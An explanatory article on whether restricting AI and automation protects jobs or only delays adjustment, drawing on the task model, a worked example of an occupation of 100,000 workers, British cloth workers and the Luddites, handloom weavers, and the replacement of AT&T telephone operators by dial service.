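# Does restricting AI protect jobs or only delay adjustment? The evidence from automation and attempts to slow it

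## How automation changes employment, and what a restriction can change

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do. Since the Industrial Revolution, it has made goods cheaper and raised average incomes, but it has also eliminated the trades of particular groups of workers. People have tried to slow it for nearly as long as it has existed. Governments have banned machines, unions have bargained over them, and economists have proposed taxing them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because it affects office and professional work. Some governments, unions and heads of AI companies now want to slow AI, partly to protect workers. Critics answer that a restriction only postpones changes that workers will have to make anyway.

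An occupation can lose the same number of jobs through layoffs or by not replacing workers who retire, but the two affect its workers very differently. Both sides often overlook this difference when they speak of "jobs" as a single quantity. This section therefore covers first how automation changes employment, and then which of those changes a restriction could alter.

### Tasks, displacement and reinstatement

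Most economists who study automation use some version of the task model, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, uses the example of a car, which has to be designed, assembled and welded. Once a robot can weld for less than a welder costs, the firm uses the robot instead. Any other tasks in the welder's job remain.

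The welder has suffered displacement, which is the loss of people's work to a machine or program. But the car has also become cheaper to make. Buyers get more cars for their money or spend the difference elsewhere, and the extra output needs labour in tasks that machines cannot do. The amount of extra output depends on how much the robot saves. If the automated tasks made up 6% of a firm's costs, a machine that does them 5% more cheaply lowers total costs by 0.3%, while one that does them at half price lowers total costs by 3%. Both machines displace the same workers, but the half-price machine saves ten times as much money.

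For any group of workers the model then gives a simple sum, leaving aside shifts in which products people buy:

change in demand for the group's labour ≈ growth of total output − share of the group's tasks lost to machines

If automation takes over 10% of a group's tasks and the economy grows by 3% as a result, demand for the group's labour falls by about 7%. If its members can move easily into other tasks, the loss is spread across the whole workforce, and cheaper goods more than make up for it. If they cannot move, they bear nearly all of it themselves. In the model, automation lowers a group's real wages and employment only when its members cannot move easily and the cost savings are also small. Restrepo calls machines with small savings "so-so" technologies, a term from his earlier work with the economist Daron Acemoglu.

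Automation alone would crowd people into fewer and fewer tasks, but the variety of work has grown because new tasks keep appearing. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the term "reinstatement" for the way new tasks or occupations employ people again after automation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, give the example of electricians. A robot that installs cable would take work from them, whereas fibre optics, computer networks and lighting that detects whether a room is occupied gave them new kinds of installations to plan and maintain.

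Reinstatement does not always keep pace with displacement, though. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. New work also builds up gradually. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, matched the job descriptions that Americans wrote on census survey forms to the dates when each job title entered the official list. In 2011–2023, 18.3% of workers held jobs whose titles had appeared since 1970. (An older method, which inferred the number from the share of new titles in each occupation, gave about one in three.) That share took some four or five decades to build up, whereas an occupation can lose almost all its workers in ten years.

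### Why employment can rise or fall

The model does not determine whether automation raises or lowers employment overall, and historically it has done both, sometimes in the same industry. *Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of American textiles. For more than a century, machines reduced the labour needed for each yard of cloth, but the number of textile workers grew because people who owned few clothes bought far more as prices fell. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes, and demand no longer kept up with the machines, which continued to improve at about the same rate. The number of cotton textile workers fell from 400,000 in 1940 to fewer than 20,000 by 2020, though trade caused some of the later losses. The number of bank tellers, by contrast, grew after cash machines took over much of their cash handling.

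Bessen and colleagues conclude that demand for the product is critical to what happens to jobs. Restrepo thinks this emphasis is misplaced for the economy as a whole. A firm that automates can grow by taking customers from firms that don't, so its hiring is a poor guide to total employment. In one study that Bessen and colleagues list, employment in Spain rose at firms that adopted robots and fell at firms that did not, which fits his warning. The two views are compatible because they apply to different groups of workers. A union deciding whether to oppose a machine needs to know how many more customers a lower price would bring, while a finance ministry concerned with total employment needs to know how much the machine saves and how easily workers can move between jobs.

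In the United States, automation has rarely eliminated whole occupations. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen and colleagues found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But past machines took over a few tasks at a time, so this record is weaker evidence about AI systems that can take on many of an occupation's tasks together. The task model also sets no minimum for labour's share of income. Autor and colleagues discuss a limiting case, due to Susskind, in which that share approaches zero as machines take over ever more tasks.

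### Incumbents and entrants

When an occupation shrinks, the loss can fall on incumbents, who already work in it when the technology arrives, or on entrants, mostly young people who would have been hired later. Each incumbent has more to lose, because someone who has spent years learning a trade finds that the knowledge has little value in another job. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the harm to be worse when automation comes quickly. Entrants have not yet made that investment. They lose a job they could have had, and many never know they would have been hired.

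Even without restrictions, part of the job loss in a shrinking occupation falls on new entrants. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job Is "Getting Old"*, studied 330 US occupations between 1980 and 2005. The average age of workers rose by 3.3 years over that period as the baby boomers aged. For each percentage point that an occupation's share of total employment fell, the average age of its workers rose by a further 0.78 years. Young people had stopped entering these occupations, while older workers had reason to stay because their skills were hard to use elsewhere.

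Entrants to the labour market can lose out too. In places that had depended on routine work, young people with some college education moved largely into better-paid occupations, while those without it went into low-paid ones. Older workers also went mostly into low-paid work, even if they had been to college. New occupations do little to correct this, since Autor and colleagues find that workers under 30 and the highly educated are the most likely to hold the new jobs. Reinstatement may therefore restore the number of jobs without employing the people who lost out. Adjustment means what displaced workers and entrants then do, whether they take new jobs, retrain, relocate or leave the labour force.

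The gentlest way for an occupation to shrink is attrition, as workers retire or leave voluntarily. In most US occupations, departures create many more openings than growth does, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Separations*. An employer who leaves those openings unfilled can cut its workforce without firing anyone, provided the cuts are slow enough.

### Development, adoption and dismissal

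Laws and contracts can restrict automation at three stages. A restriction on development limits how a technology is built, for example by capping the computing power a company may use to train an AI system. A restriction on adoption limits how employers use existing technology, as when a law reserves a task for a licensed person. A restriction on dismissal lets employers install the technology but limits their ability to fire the workers it replaces.

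These rules fail in different ways. A limit on development holds back new tasks as well as automation, because the same invention often brings both. Computers, for example, took over clerical work but also made new products possible. A limit on adoption keeps the task in human hands, but customers pay higher prices. If they can buy from a place without the rule, the protected firms lose sales and the jobs disappear anyway. A limit on dismissal still allows savings from automation, but an employer who cannot fire existing workers has a strong reason to stop hiring, which hurts people entering the workforce.

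A limit on adopting a technology also has no effect unless it makes employers adopt it more slowly than they otherwise would. Employers may not use a technology as soon as engineers invent it, because of its cost, poor early versions and cases it handles badly. In 2013 a panel of machine-learning experts, working with the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, judged the jobs of accountants and loan officers fully automatable. Bessen and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that people were still doing both.

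### Three tests

The simplest test of a restriction is whether it changes the final number of jobs. A permanent limit on adoption might do so within one occupation, but a temporary limit will usually only delay the change. A limit can even reduce employment if it keeps prices high in an industry where cheaper goods would have attracted many new buyers, as cheap cloth once did. Saving jobs in one occupation may also eliminate jobs in others, because customers who pay more for the protected service have less to spend elsewhere.

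Even if a restriction doesn't preserve the number of jobs, it may change who bears the loss, so it is too simple to say that it "only delays" adjustment. A ten-year delay is long enough for many current workers to retire and for school-leavers to choose other work, so the people who eventually go without these jobs are largely not the people who would have lost them.

The Dutch workers whom Bessen and colleagues followed lost about 11% of one year's earnings, on average, in the five years after their firm automated. That average includes workers who kept their jobs. Automation led fewer than 13% of the workers to leave, so if the leavers bore the whole loss, they lost an average of at least 85% of a year's pay. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States*, a 2026 working paper, finds that cumulative earnings through 2020 were about 5% lower for people who in 2000 worked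 in an occupation that later shrank by a quarter or more. A restriction helps these workers if it reduces such losses, for instance by giving them time to find the next job before the old one ends.

### An occupation of 100,000

A hypothetical occupation shows how much the speed of automation matters by itself. It employs 100,000 people, and technology will eliminate 60,000 of their jobs, the same number each year. Each year, 5% of those employed at the start of the year leave for reasons unrelated to automation.

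If the decline takes three years, 20,000 jobs disappear each year. In the first year, 5,000 people leave voluntarily and employers dismiss the other 15,000. Fewer people leave voluntarily as the workforce shrinks, so dismissals rise to 16,000 in the second year and 17,000 in the third, for a total of 48,000. If the decline takes 15 years, only 4,000 jobs disappear each year. In each of the first five years, more than 4,000 people leave voluntarily, so employers hire a few replacements. Dismissals begin in the seventh year and total 9,000 by the end of the decline.

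The table shows the occupation over 15 years on each path. It also includes a ban that lasts 12 years, followed by the three-year decline.

| Path | Dismissed | Left anyway | Hired | Posts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Decline over 3 years, then stable | 48,000 | 36,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| Decline over 15 years | 9,000 | 54,000 | 3,000 | 40,000 |
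| Ban for 12 years, then decline over 3 | 48,000 | 72,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |

The same 60,000 posts vanish on all three paths with automation. The slow decline spares 39,000 people a dismissal, and part of the price is that employers hire 3,000 people in 15 years where they would otherwise have hired 24,000. More of the loss falls on entrants, and it falls quietly: nobody receives a notice. (Economists studying office work since the release of ChatGPT have looked for just this pattern.)

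The example leaves out lost output, which can be large. The slow decline keeps people at the old work for 360,000 more worker-years than the three-year decline, or about nine for every dismissal it avoids. In each of those years, society gives up whatever the machine would have saved. If a dismissal costs a worker one year's pay, the delay is worthwhile only if the machine saves less than about 11% of a year's pay per post. If a dismissal costs three years' pay, the threshold rises to about a third. This estimate is rough because it ignores what entrants lose, but formal models of the best speed of automation involve the same kind of trade-off. It also suggests that delay sacrifices the least output for so-so technologies, which do the most harm to workers who cannot move.

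New jobs that arrive later are also left out, and they could change the result in either direction. A worker dismissed in the twelfth year may find occupations that did not exist in the second. But restricting the technology could also hold back some of those occupations, because about a third of the recent new work that Autor and colleagues counted was linked to technology.

The delay may also be wasted. Under the 12-year ban, as many people lose their jobs as under no restriction, only later, and in the meantime employers recruit 60,000 newcomers into an occupation that is about to collapse. Fewer people lose their jobs in the 15-year decline because the occupation shrinks a little every year, as employers leave vacancies unfilled and young people choose other work. A rule that keeps the occupation at full size until the day it lapses prevents this gradual adjustment.

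## British cloth workers and the laws against machines

A statute from the reign of Edward VI (1547–1553) banned gig mills in England for some 250 years. These labour-saving machines raised the nap, or surface fibres, of woollen cloth so that workers could trim it smooth. Clothiers, the merchants who organised cloth-making, never entirely stopped using them. Around 1800, when more clothiers began using gig mills on fine cloth, the workers who finished cloth by hand demanded that the authorities enforce the ban.

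These finishers, called shearmen in the West of England and croppers in Yorkshire, raised the nap by hand and cut it level with shears that weighed 40 or 50 pounds. In Wiltshire they earned about 12 shillings a week in 1803, while broadloom weavers earned between 7.5 and 10. British History Online's *Textile industries since 1550*, a history of the Wiltshire trade, attributes the difference to the finishers' control over entry to the trade. In 1788 the finishers made their own rules limiting apprentices and sent threatening letters to masters who ignored them.

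The gig mill threatened most of that work. According to *Horningsham Mills*, a local history, a man and a boy using one could do in two hours what thirty men did in a day. The figure may be inflated, but 500 shearmen took the threat seriously enough to destroy the Horningsham machine in August 1767.

### Enforcement, suspension and repeal

In the 1790s clothiers in Gloucestershire began finishing fine cloth on gig mills, and their workers let them. The mills produced better cloth, and Wiltshire lost trade to Gloucestershire. When Wiltshire clothiers adopted the mills during a slump after 1801, shearmen at Warminster went on strike and a mill burned down, in what the Tolpuddle Martyrs museum calls the "Wiltshire Outrages". The shearmen also tried to get the Tudor statute enforced, while weavers revived other disused rules about their own trade.

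Parliament suspended the old woollen statutes in 1803 and renewed the suspension each year while it decided what to do. The committee that reported in 1806 asked mainly whether gig mills damaged the cloth. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, recounts that the committee's members saw no reason to enforce the ban once they accepted that the machines did the work as well as hands or better. The shearmen had relied on a law about quality to protect their jobs, so this finding left them without a case. The statute also did not cover the shearing frame, a newer machine that worked the shears mechanically. The *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809* then repealed the old rules and allowed people from any branch of the trade to set up anywhere in Great Britain.

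Violence held the machines back more than the statute did. According to British History Online, the disturbances of 1802 delayed finishing machinery in Wiltshire even though the shearmen lost their campaign. But some clothiers avoided trouble by sending their cloth elsewhere for finishing, so shearmen who kept a gig mill out of their town could still lose the work.

### The Luddites

The machine-breakers of 1811–1816 signed their threats with the name of Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice. Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, shows that the name covered three separate disputes. In Nottinghamshire, stocking knitters objected to falling piece rates and to wide frames, which made flat cloth that was cut and sewn into cheap stockings. Many employers agreed to pay the old rates, but they could not make the rest do the same, and the attacks resumed. Lancashire weavers attacked power looms,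 and Yorkshire croppers attacked shearing frames.

In the Midlands alone, Luddites carried out at least 100 attacks and destroyed about 1,000 of some 25,000 stocking frames, according to Horn (2005), *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, the government sent 12,000 troops, and the authorities hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812–1813. Smaller waves of attacks continued until early 1817.

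The Yorkshire dispute is the clearest example of intimidation restricting the adoption of machines. Employers had been slow to install shearing frames, partly because they feared reprisals. A few large mills installed them from 1807 onwards. When trade slumped, small master finishers could no longer compete by hand and reluctantly bought frames too. By early April 1812, most of these small masters had taken down their frames or lost them to croppers, who smashed them. The croppers then made a failed attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, which he had fortified and garrisoned with soldiers. Two weeks later, attackers shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall.

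The small masters did not reinstall their frames, but the big mills kept theirs running. Randall points out that this left the small masters to choose between more violence and losing their trade. The croppers had restricted only the employers too small to defend themselves, which gave an advantage to the mills that had mechanised most.

### Why the West declined

Historians have long compared the West of England, where workers held machines back, with Yorkshire, where machines spread sooner. The lag was longest in weaving. Yorkshire weavers took up the fly-shuttle, which let one person work a broad loom that had needed two, soon after 1760. In Wiltshire, an attempt to introduce it in 1792 caused unrest that dragoons had to put down, and in 1803 most of the county's weavers had never seen one. It probably came into general use there only late in the Napoleonic Wars, about half a century after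 Yorkshire. The lag was shorter in finishing. Shearing frames spread quickly in the Wiltshire town of Trowbridge after 1816, less than a decade after Yorkshire's large mills began installing them.

The western trade did shrink. Bradford-on-Avon had 19 cloth manufacturers in 1820 and five in 1833, and the town lost about a quarter of its people in the decade after 1842. Wiltshire still had just over 3,000 mill workers in 1838, and nearly as many cloth workers outside the mills. By 1948 the county's industry employed fewer than 2,000 people, although it produced more cloth than ever. Yorkshire's output grew faster, and western cloth workers were still migrating there around 1840, as *The Industrial Revolution* notes.

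The dates don't fit well with the old explanation that workers' resistance was to blame. Wiltshire flourished until 1815 with few of the disputed machines, and declined as they arrived. Gloucestershire had accepted the gig mill, yet its weavers were also struggling against Yorkshire, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. Comparing Bradford with Trowbridge gives the old explanation some support. Bradford's weavers rioted against the fly-shuttle as late as 1822, and the town's cloth industry collapsed, while Trowbridge, where such riots seem to have stopped after 1792, still had 19 mills in 1838. But the two towns also made different cloth, and Trowbridge specialised in kerseymere, a narrow twilled fabric that was the only English woollen cloth whose exports grew up to 1825.

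The West of England also had inventors. In *19th century textile invention in the West of England*, Ponting (1982) sees little difference in inventiveness between the West and the North. An engineer named Lewis, from Brimscombe near Stroud in Gloucestershire, patented a rotary cloth cutter in 1815. His machines ended what remained of hand shearing in the North, and sold so well in Yorkshire that by 1831 people called all rotary cutters "Lewises".

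Coal was much cheaper in Leeds than in Wiltshire, which explains part of the difference. Yorkshire's woollen mills had at least five steam engines by 1796, nine years before Trowbridge had its first. But the best-placed Wiltshire mills got coal more cheaply than remote Yorkshire ones. British History Online gives more weight to markets. Demand for Wiltshire's fine cloth could not grow much, and foreign tariffs closed many of its outlets after the war. Later in the century customers turned to worsteds, smoother fabrics that few Wiltshire mills managed to make. The same history says the question can't be settled without more research on both regions. On this evidence, resistance to machines was at most a minor cause of the long decline. The better evidence that a restriction moved work elsewhere comes from the 1790s, when Wiltshire lost orders to Gloucestershire.

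### The handloom weavers

Cotton weavers had no statute against the power loom, so their case shows what happened without a legal restriction. They are also the best-measured group. The estimates below come from *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2017), in which Allen checked them against the amount of yarn woven by hand.

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
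|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Mechanized spinning had created most of these jobs. Spinning mills flooded the market with cheap yarn in the 1780s, and manufacturers competed for people to weave it. Between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its earlier ratio to building labourers' pay. These high wages made it profitable to replace weavers even with a machine slower than they were. A good hand weaver averaged 65 passes of the shuttle a minute over the working day. In Allen's cost model a power loom could undercut him at 33, provided the mill also had a machine to prepare the yarn. The first commercial loom ran at 35.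 If weavers' pay had stayed at its earlier ratio to labourers' pay, the loom would have needed about 70, a speed that engineers did not reach until around 1820.

The weavers' pay fell well before their numbers did. Earnings collapsed in the 1820s, yet there were almost as many weavers in 1832 as in 1820. Low pay slowed the adoption of machines, because a mill owner saved less by replacing a cheaper worker. Allen finds the same pattern in Ulster, where linen manufacturers kept to hand looms until famine and emigration pushed up wages in the 1850s. In England the delay in effect came at the expense of the weavers' earnings. By the middle of the century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

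Machine-breaking did little to help the cloth workers. In 1826, rioters in Lancashire smashed about 1,000 power looms, according to Horn. That was about 7% of the number in use in 1820, and by 1832 there were 100,000.

People entered handloom weaving while it paid well, and kept entering after pay fell because it was easy to take up. Plain weaving was quick to learn, and the loom cost little and fit in the weaver's cottage. Women who had lost their spinning work, Irish migrants and discharged soldiers all took it up, and weavers put their children to work at the loom as each piece of cloth earned less. Most of the men could not move to the factories, because mills hired mainly women, at lower wages. If each power-loom weaver minded two looms, as Allen assumes, the 225,000 looms of 1845 employed about 112,000 weavers, plus their assistants. Reinstatement replaced many of the lost jobs within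 the same industry, but most of the new jobs went to other people.

In 1834 and 1835, a House of Commons select committee heard the weavers' petitions. Two of the proposed remedies were a legal minimum rate of pay for weaving and a tax on power looms, a forerunner of modern robot taxes. Parliament enacted neither.

Allen's model suggests that the two measures would have worked against each other. A higher wage for hand weavers would have made power looms more profitable and sped up their adoption, unless the tax was large enough to cancel the gain. By 1836 power looms averaged about 100 passes a minute, so their cost advantage was already large. A tax heavy enough to close the gap would have raised the price of cloth that Britain sold largely abroad. It would also have drawn even more people into hand weaving, since it did not limit entry to the trade. A royal commission that studied the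 weavers a few years later offered little beyond advice to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

### What the delays changed

Historians can detect no lasting gain in jobs from the cloth workers' resistance. Hand shearing and hand weaving shrank to almost nothing whether or not workers had resisted. In Wiltshire, resistance did delay the losses, but to a time when other work was harder to find. Around 1790, carding machines displaced the men who prepared wool by hand, but the trade was booming and the extra yarn created enough weaving work to absorb them. The shearmen kept shearing frames out through most of the war. The frames then spread after 1816, as the trade began to stagnate and weavers themselves were short of work. Some hand finishing lasted beyond 1840, so a number of older men probably stayed in the trade until they stopped working.

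How much a man lost depended heavily on whether he kept his job. At one Trowbridge firm in 1833, the 41 men who worked the cutting machines and gig mills averaged almost 13 shillings a week, slightly more, before adjusting for prices, than hand finishers had earned thirty years earlier. That average excludes everyone the machines had displaced. In 1840, weavers in the same town reported earning about 11 shillings for a full week's work, but unemployment cut their average over the year to half that.

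The cotton weavers' experience also suggests that slow adoption is not enough to protect incumbents unless recruitment falls too. Power looms took some forty years to replace hand looms, which was ample time for the workforce to shrink by attrition. But newcomers kept replacing those who left, and they competed with incumbents for work as pay fell. The number of weavers finally dropped between 1832 and 1845, by almost 10% a year, about twice the rate of voluntary departure in the hypothetical occupation described earlier.

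Farm workers may have won a longer delay. Threshing, the separation of grain from straw, was the main winter job in the countryside until machines began to do in weeks what had taken months, as the economists Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth explain in a brief quoted in *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Labourers rioted about 3,000 times between 1830 and 1832, and threshing machines were their main target. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth found more riots where there were more machines. Farmers might have bought machines in places that were already troubled, so the economists also compared parishes by their share of heavy soil, which affected whether parishes adopted the machines but which they assume had no separate effect on rioting. This comparison also suggested that the machines were an important cause. There were fewer riots where labourers could find other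 work.

An earlier version of the study, the 2017 working paper *Rage Against the Machines*, also reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. The published article's abstract omits this result, so it deserves some caution. If it holds, a plausible explanation for the difference from Wiltshire is that farmland cannot move to another county, and tariffs on imported grain sheltered English farmers from foreign competition until 1846.

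Cloth was easy to carry, and a buyer who wanted a gig-mill finish could get it from Gloucestershire. Opponents of slowing AI in a single country expect work to leave in the same way, and evidence from the 1790s supports them where customers can easily buy from a place without the restriction. It is much weaker evidence about a rule that covers a whole market. The Tudor statute applied throughout England, but the authorities never enforced it widely enough to show how such a rule would work.

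## American telephone operators, 1920–1940

Until the 1920s, operators connected almost every American telephone call by hand. A caller told the operator the number, and the operator joined the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran most of the country's telephone service, installed machines to do this work in more than half of its network. Union representatives argued with AT&T executives at congressional hearings, but Congress did not restrict the machines. AT&T converted one city at a time, so economists can compare women in cities that lost these jobs with women in similar cities that still had them.

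By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half of its workers were operators. They made up roughly 2% of all working women and 4% of young, white, American-born working women, the group from which AT&T mostly recruited. The company hired no Black operators until after 1940. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so many women held the job at some point, including about one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900.

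### Why AT&T took so long

Almon Strowger invented the mechanical telephone switch in 1889. In the version that AT&T later adopted, each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until the two lines were connected. AT&T did not open its first dial exchange until 1919, and it closed its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses AT&T's archives to explain why the company was slow to replace operators with machines. Early machines were no cheaper or better than operators. Call switching was also tied to nearly everything else the company did. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who had the wrong number. Callers asked for exchanges by name, so AT&T had to add letters to the numbered dial. It also had to replace telephones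 and directories, teach the public to dial and persuade regulators to approve new rates. In the paper's model, connected tasks cost less when they use the same technology, so automating one of them pays only if the machine saves more than the mismatch costs.

Growth eventually made operators too expensive in big cities. A network of N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended switching machines for large cities and expected them to reduce the number of operators there by 70–80%. Small towns had less to gain. If costs rise in proportion to the number of possible connections, a town with a tenth of a city's subscribers saves about a hundredth as much. By 1940 AT&T and smaller companies had switched at least part of the service to machines in 98% of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied,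 but in only 7% of those outside the top 500.

A legal limit on automatic switching would have changed little in most small towns before 1940, because the telephone companies had not yet found it worthwhile to convert them. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephone system, also took more than sixty years to finish converting.

### Comparing cities

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dated each city's switch to dial service, or "cutover", from an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Its main sample has 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had a cutover by 1940. In cities of this size, AT&T usually converted every subscriber at once, in a few minutes. Similar cities could switch many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, kept its operators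 until March 1939.

The economists used an event study, which tracks changes in cities by the number of years before or after their cutover and compares them with changes in cities that had not converted. They allowed for different trends in larger and smaller cities, since size was the best predictor of a cutover. Before the cutovers, young women's employment had moved in much the same way in both groups. After a cutover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell immediately by 50–80% and stayed down. The lost jobs were nearly 2% of all the jobs this group held in the city.

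Yet the share of these young women in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, whereas it would have fallen by 0.66 points if nothing had replaced the operator jobs. The margin of error is roughly 0.8 points either way, so this result alone cannot firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The evidence on where young women went instead makes a full recovery more believable.

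### The jobs that absorbed entrants

Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points after a cutover. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points, and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that restaurants would have gained only 0.06 points and secretarial work 0.18 if the would-be operators had spread across other occupations in proportion to their size. Teenagers went mainly into restaurants. Women aged 21 to 25 were more likely to find secretarial jobs, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard.

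The evidence that later cohorts did not lose is clearer for employment than for pay. After a cutover, young women worked in occupations whose typical pay was about 1% lower on average, or 2% lower for those under 21. Those averages include women who would never have been operators, so the teenagers who worked in restaurants instead of as operators may have lost a good deal. The 1940 census, the first to record wages, shows no clear drop in young women's pay in converted cities, but the data are too noisy to rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

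Much of the growth in office jobs was reinstatement. Most of the additional secretarial workers were in local industries that had not employed any before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take patient notes, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. Restaurant jobs show no similar spread into new industries, so their growth may have been more of the same work.

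Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in the working-paper version of *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that help-wanted advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20% after cutovers to dial service, while those for stenographers and secretaries did not change.

Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found uses for women whom the telephone company no longer hired. They suggest that some lawyers and doctors had wanted stenographers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for staff. Their argument is partly by elimination, because census records cannot show why an employer created a job. Cheaper telephone service does not explain the new jobs, since companies usually raised their rates after a cutover to dialling, and dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. The would-be operators also did not push other groups out of office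 and restaurant work.

The recovery also depended on local conditions. In manufacturing cities, where most industrial jobs went to men, employers were slower to create new work for young women. The more severe the Great Depression was locally, the worse young women's employment fared after a cutover, and in the hardest-hit places it fell. Employers with too few customers had little reason to create new office jobs.

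### What incumbents lost

Measured by the number of jobs, new entrants bore most of the loss. Census figures in Feigenbaum and Gross imply that telephone companies employed about 108,000 white, American-born women under 26 as operators in 1930 and about 42,000 in 1940. Over the same decade, the number aged 26 and over rose from about 60,000 to 92,000. The network was still growing, and the work that remained, such as long-distance calls, needed experienced staff. But women who were already operators when their city converted to dial service did worse than the national totals suggest.

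Tracing these women from one census to the next was difficult because most changed their surnames when they married. The economists used FamilySearch, a public website where people build family trees and attach old records to their ancestors, to trace 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. That was fewer than one in five, so they weighted the results to make the sample more representative. They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without cutovers.

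The table shows how a cutover changed operators' situation at the next census, by their age at the previous one. The first three rows are in percentage points.

| Outcome ten years later | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.7 | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| In paid work | −4.2 | −4.1 | −2.6 (not significant) | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | +10.5 | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |
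| Typical pay of occupation, if working | −5% | −6% | −6% | −4% |

These figures are averages over all operators, most of whom would have left anyway. In cities without a cutover, only about a quarter were still operators ten years later. A cutover lowered that share by 8.7 points, so it displaced about a third of the women who would have stayed. The harm to each displaced woman was much larger than the averages in the table.

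The operators' losses differed by age. Among women over 25, paid work fell about half as much as operating jobs did, which suggests that many never found lasting work elsewhere. Younger women more often kept working but in lower-paid occupations. When the economists compared each operator only with her own matched neighbours, the older women's loss of work remained, but the effect on their occupational pay became too small to distinguish from zero.

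Without a cutover, operators who stayed in work would have been in occupations that paid about 8% more than those of similar women. The cutover removed most of that advantage. The census did not record individual earnings until 1940, so these estimates miss any pay cut within an occupation and any wages lost while looking for a job.

The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after the women lost their jobs, the telephone company had rehired 18, and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including in shops, in offices and on private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, had neither kind of job. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time, and many who found work earned less than before.

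Few displaced operators moved into other telephone jobs. Telephone companies asked local businesses to find openings for them, but Feigenbaum wrote in *Adjusting to Automation*, a Broadstreet blog post about the research, that the telephone companies left most of them to fend for themselves despite talk of retraining. An Indianapolis newspaper joked in 1925 that marriage would solve the problem, since 25 of the city's 250 operators were soon to marry. The census data show no general rise in marriage after cutovers, and only weak signs of one among older single women.

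### What a delay could have changed

Delaying the cutover could have helped incumbent operators, especially the older ones. About 60% of operators over 25 left the job within ten years even where the work was not automated, so with a ten-year delay most of them would have left before the cutover. The rest would have earned an operator's wage for longer.

An exchange needed its full staff until the night it converted, so the company would have kept recruiting, as employers did under the hypothetical 12-year ban described earlier. Operators working in Lowell in 1924 had fourteen more years before conversion than those in Lawrence, but those working in Lowell in 1939 still faced automation.

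Planned attrition could have done more. AT&T usually spent two or three years preparing an exchange. If 40% of operators left each year and the company replaced them only with temporary staff, about 22% of the permanent workforce would remain after three years, roughly the number needed after an 80% cut. AT&T did use temporary operators before cutovers. The arithmetic is too hopeful for older women, however, because they left much more slowly than their younger colleagues. A limit on dismissals, or a guaranteed transfer to another exchange, would have protected them more directly than a delay. (German manufacturers later adopted robots while largely keeping their existing workers, and hired fewer young people instead.)

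Employment among entrants did not fall, so delaying automation could not have prevented a fall. At most, a delay would have kept a better-paid first job open for some teenagers. It might also have held back the new office work, if employers created those jobs because young women had become available. According to one 1930 forecast quoted by Feigenbaum and Gross, AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities if its network kept growing at the same rate.

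Postponing a cutover from the 1920s to the early 1930s would have moved it into the Depression, when entrants had the most trouble finding other work. Wiltshire's shearmen similarly gained time but then lost their jobs in a stagnant trade. Advance notice may have been more useful than delay. In the working paper, Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that public announcements let girls nearing working age choose different schooling or a different first job, but they did not test this.

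### How far the comparison with AI goes

The loss of operator jobs was sudden, but it removed only about 2% of young women's jobs in a city and a much smaller share of all employment, while most other office work was still growing. Women could work as typists instead because automatic telephone switching did not automate typing. AI systems can do parts of many office jobs at the same time, so young workers in AI-exposed occupations may find that the most similar jobs are shrinking too.

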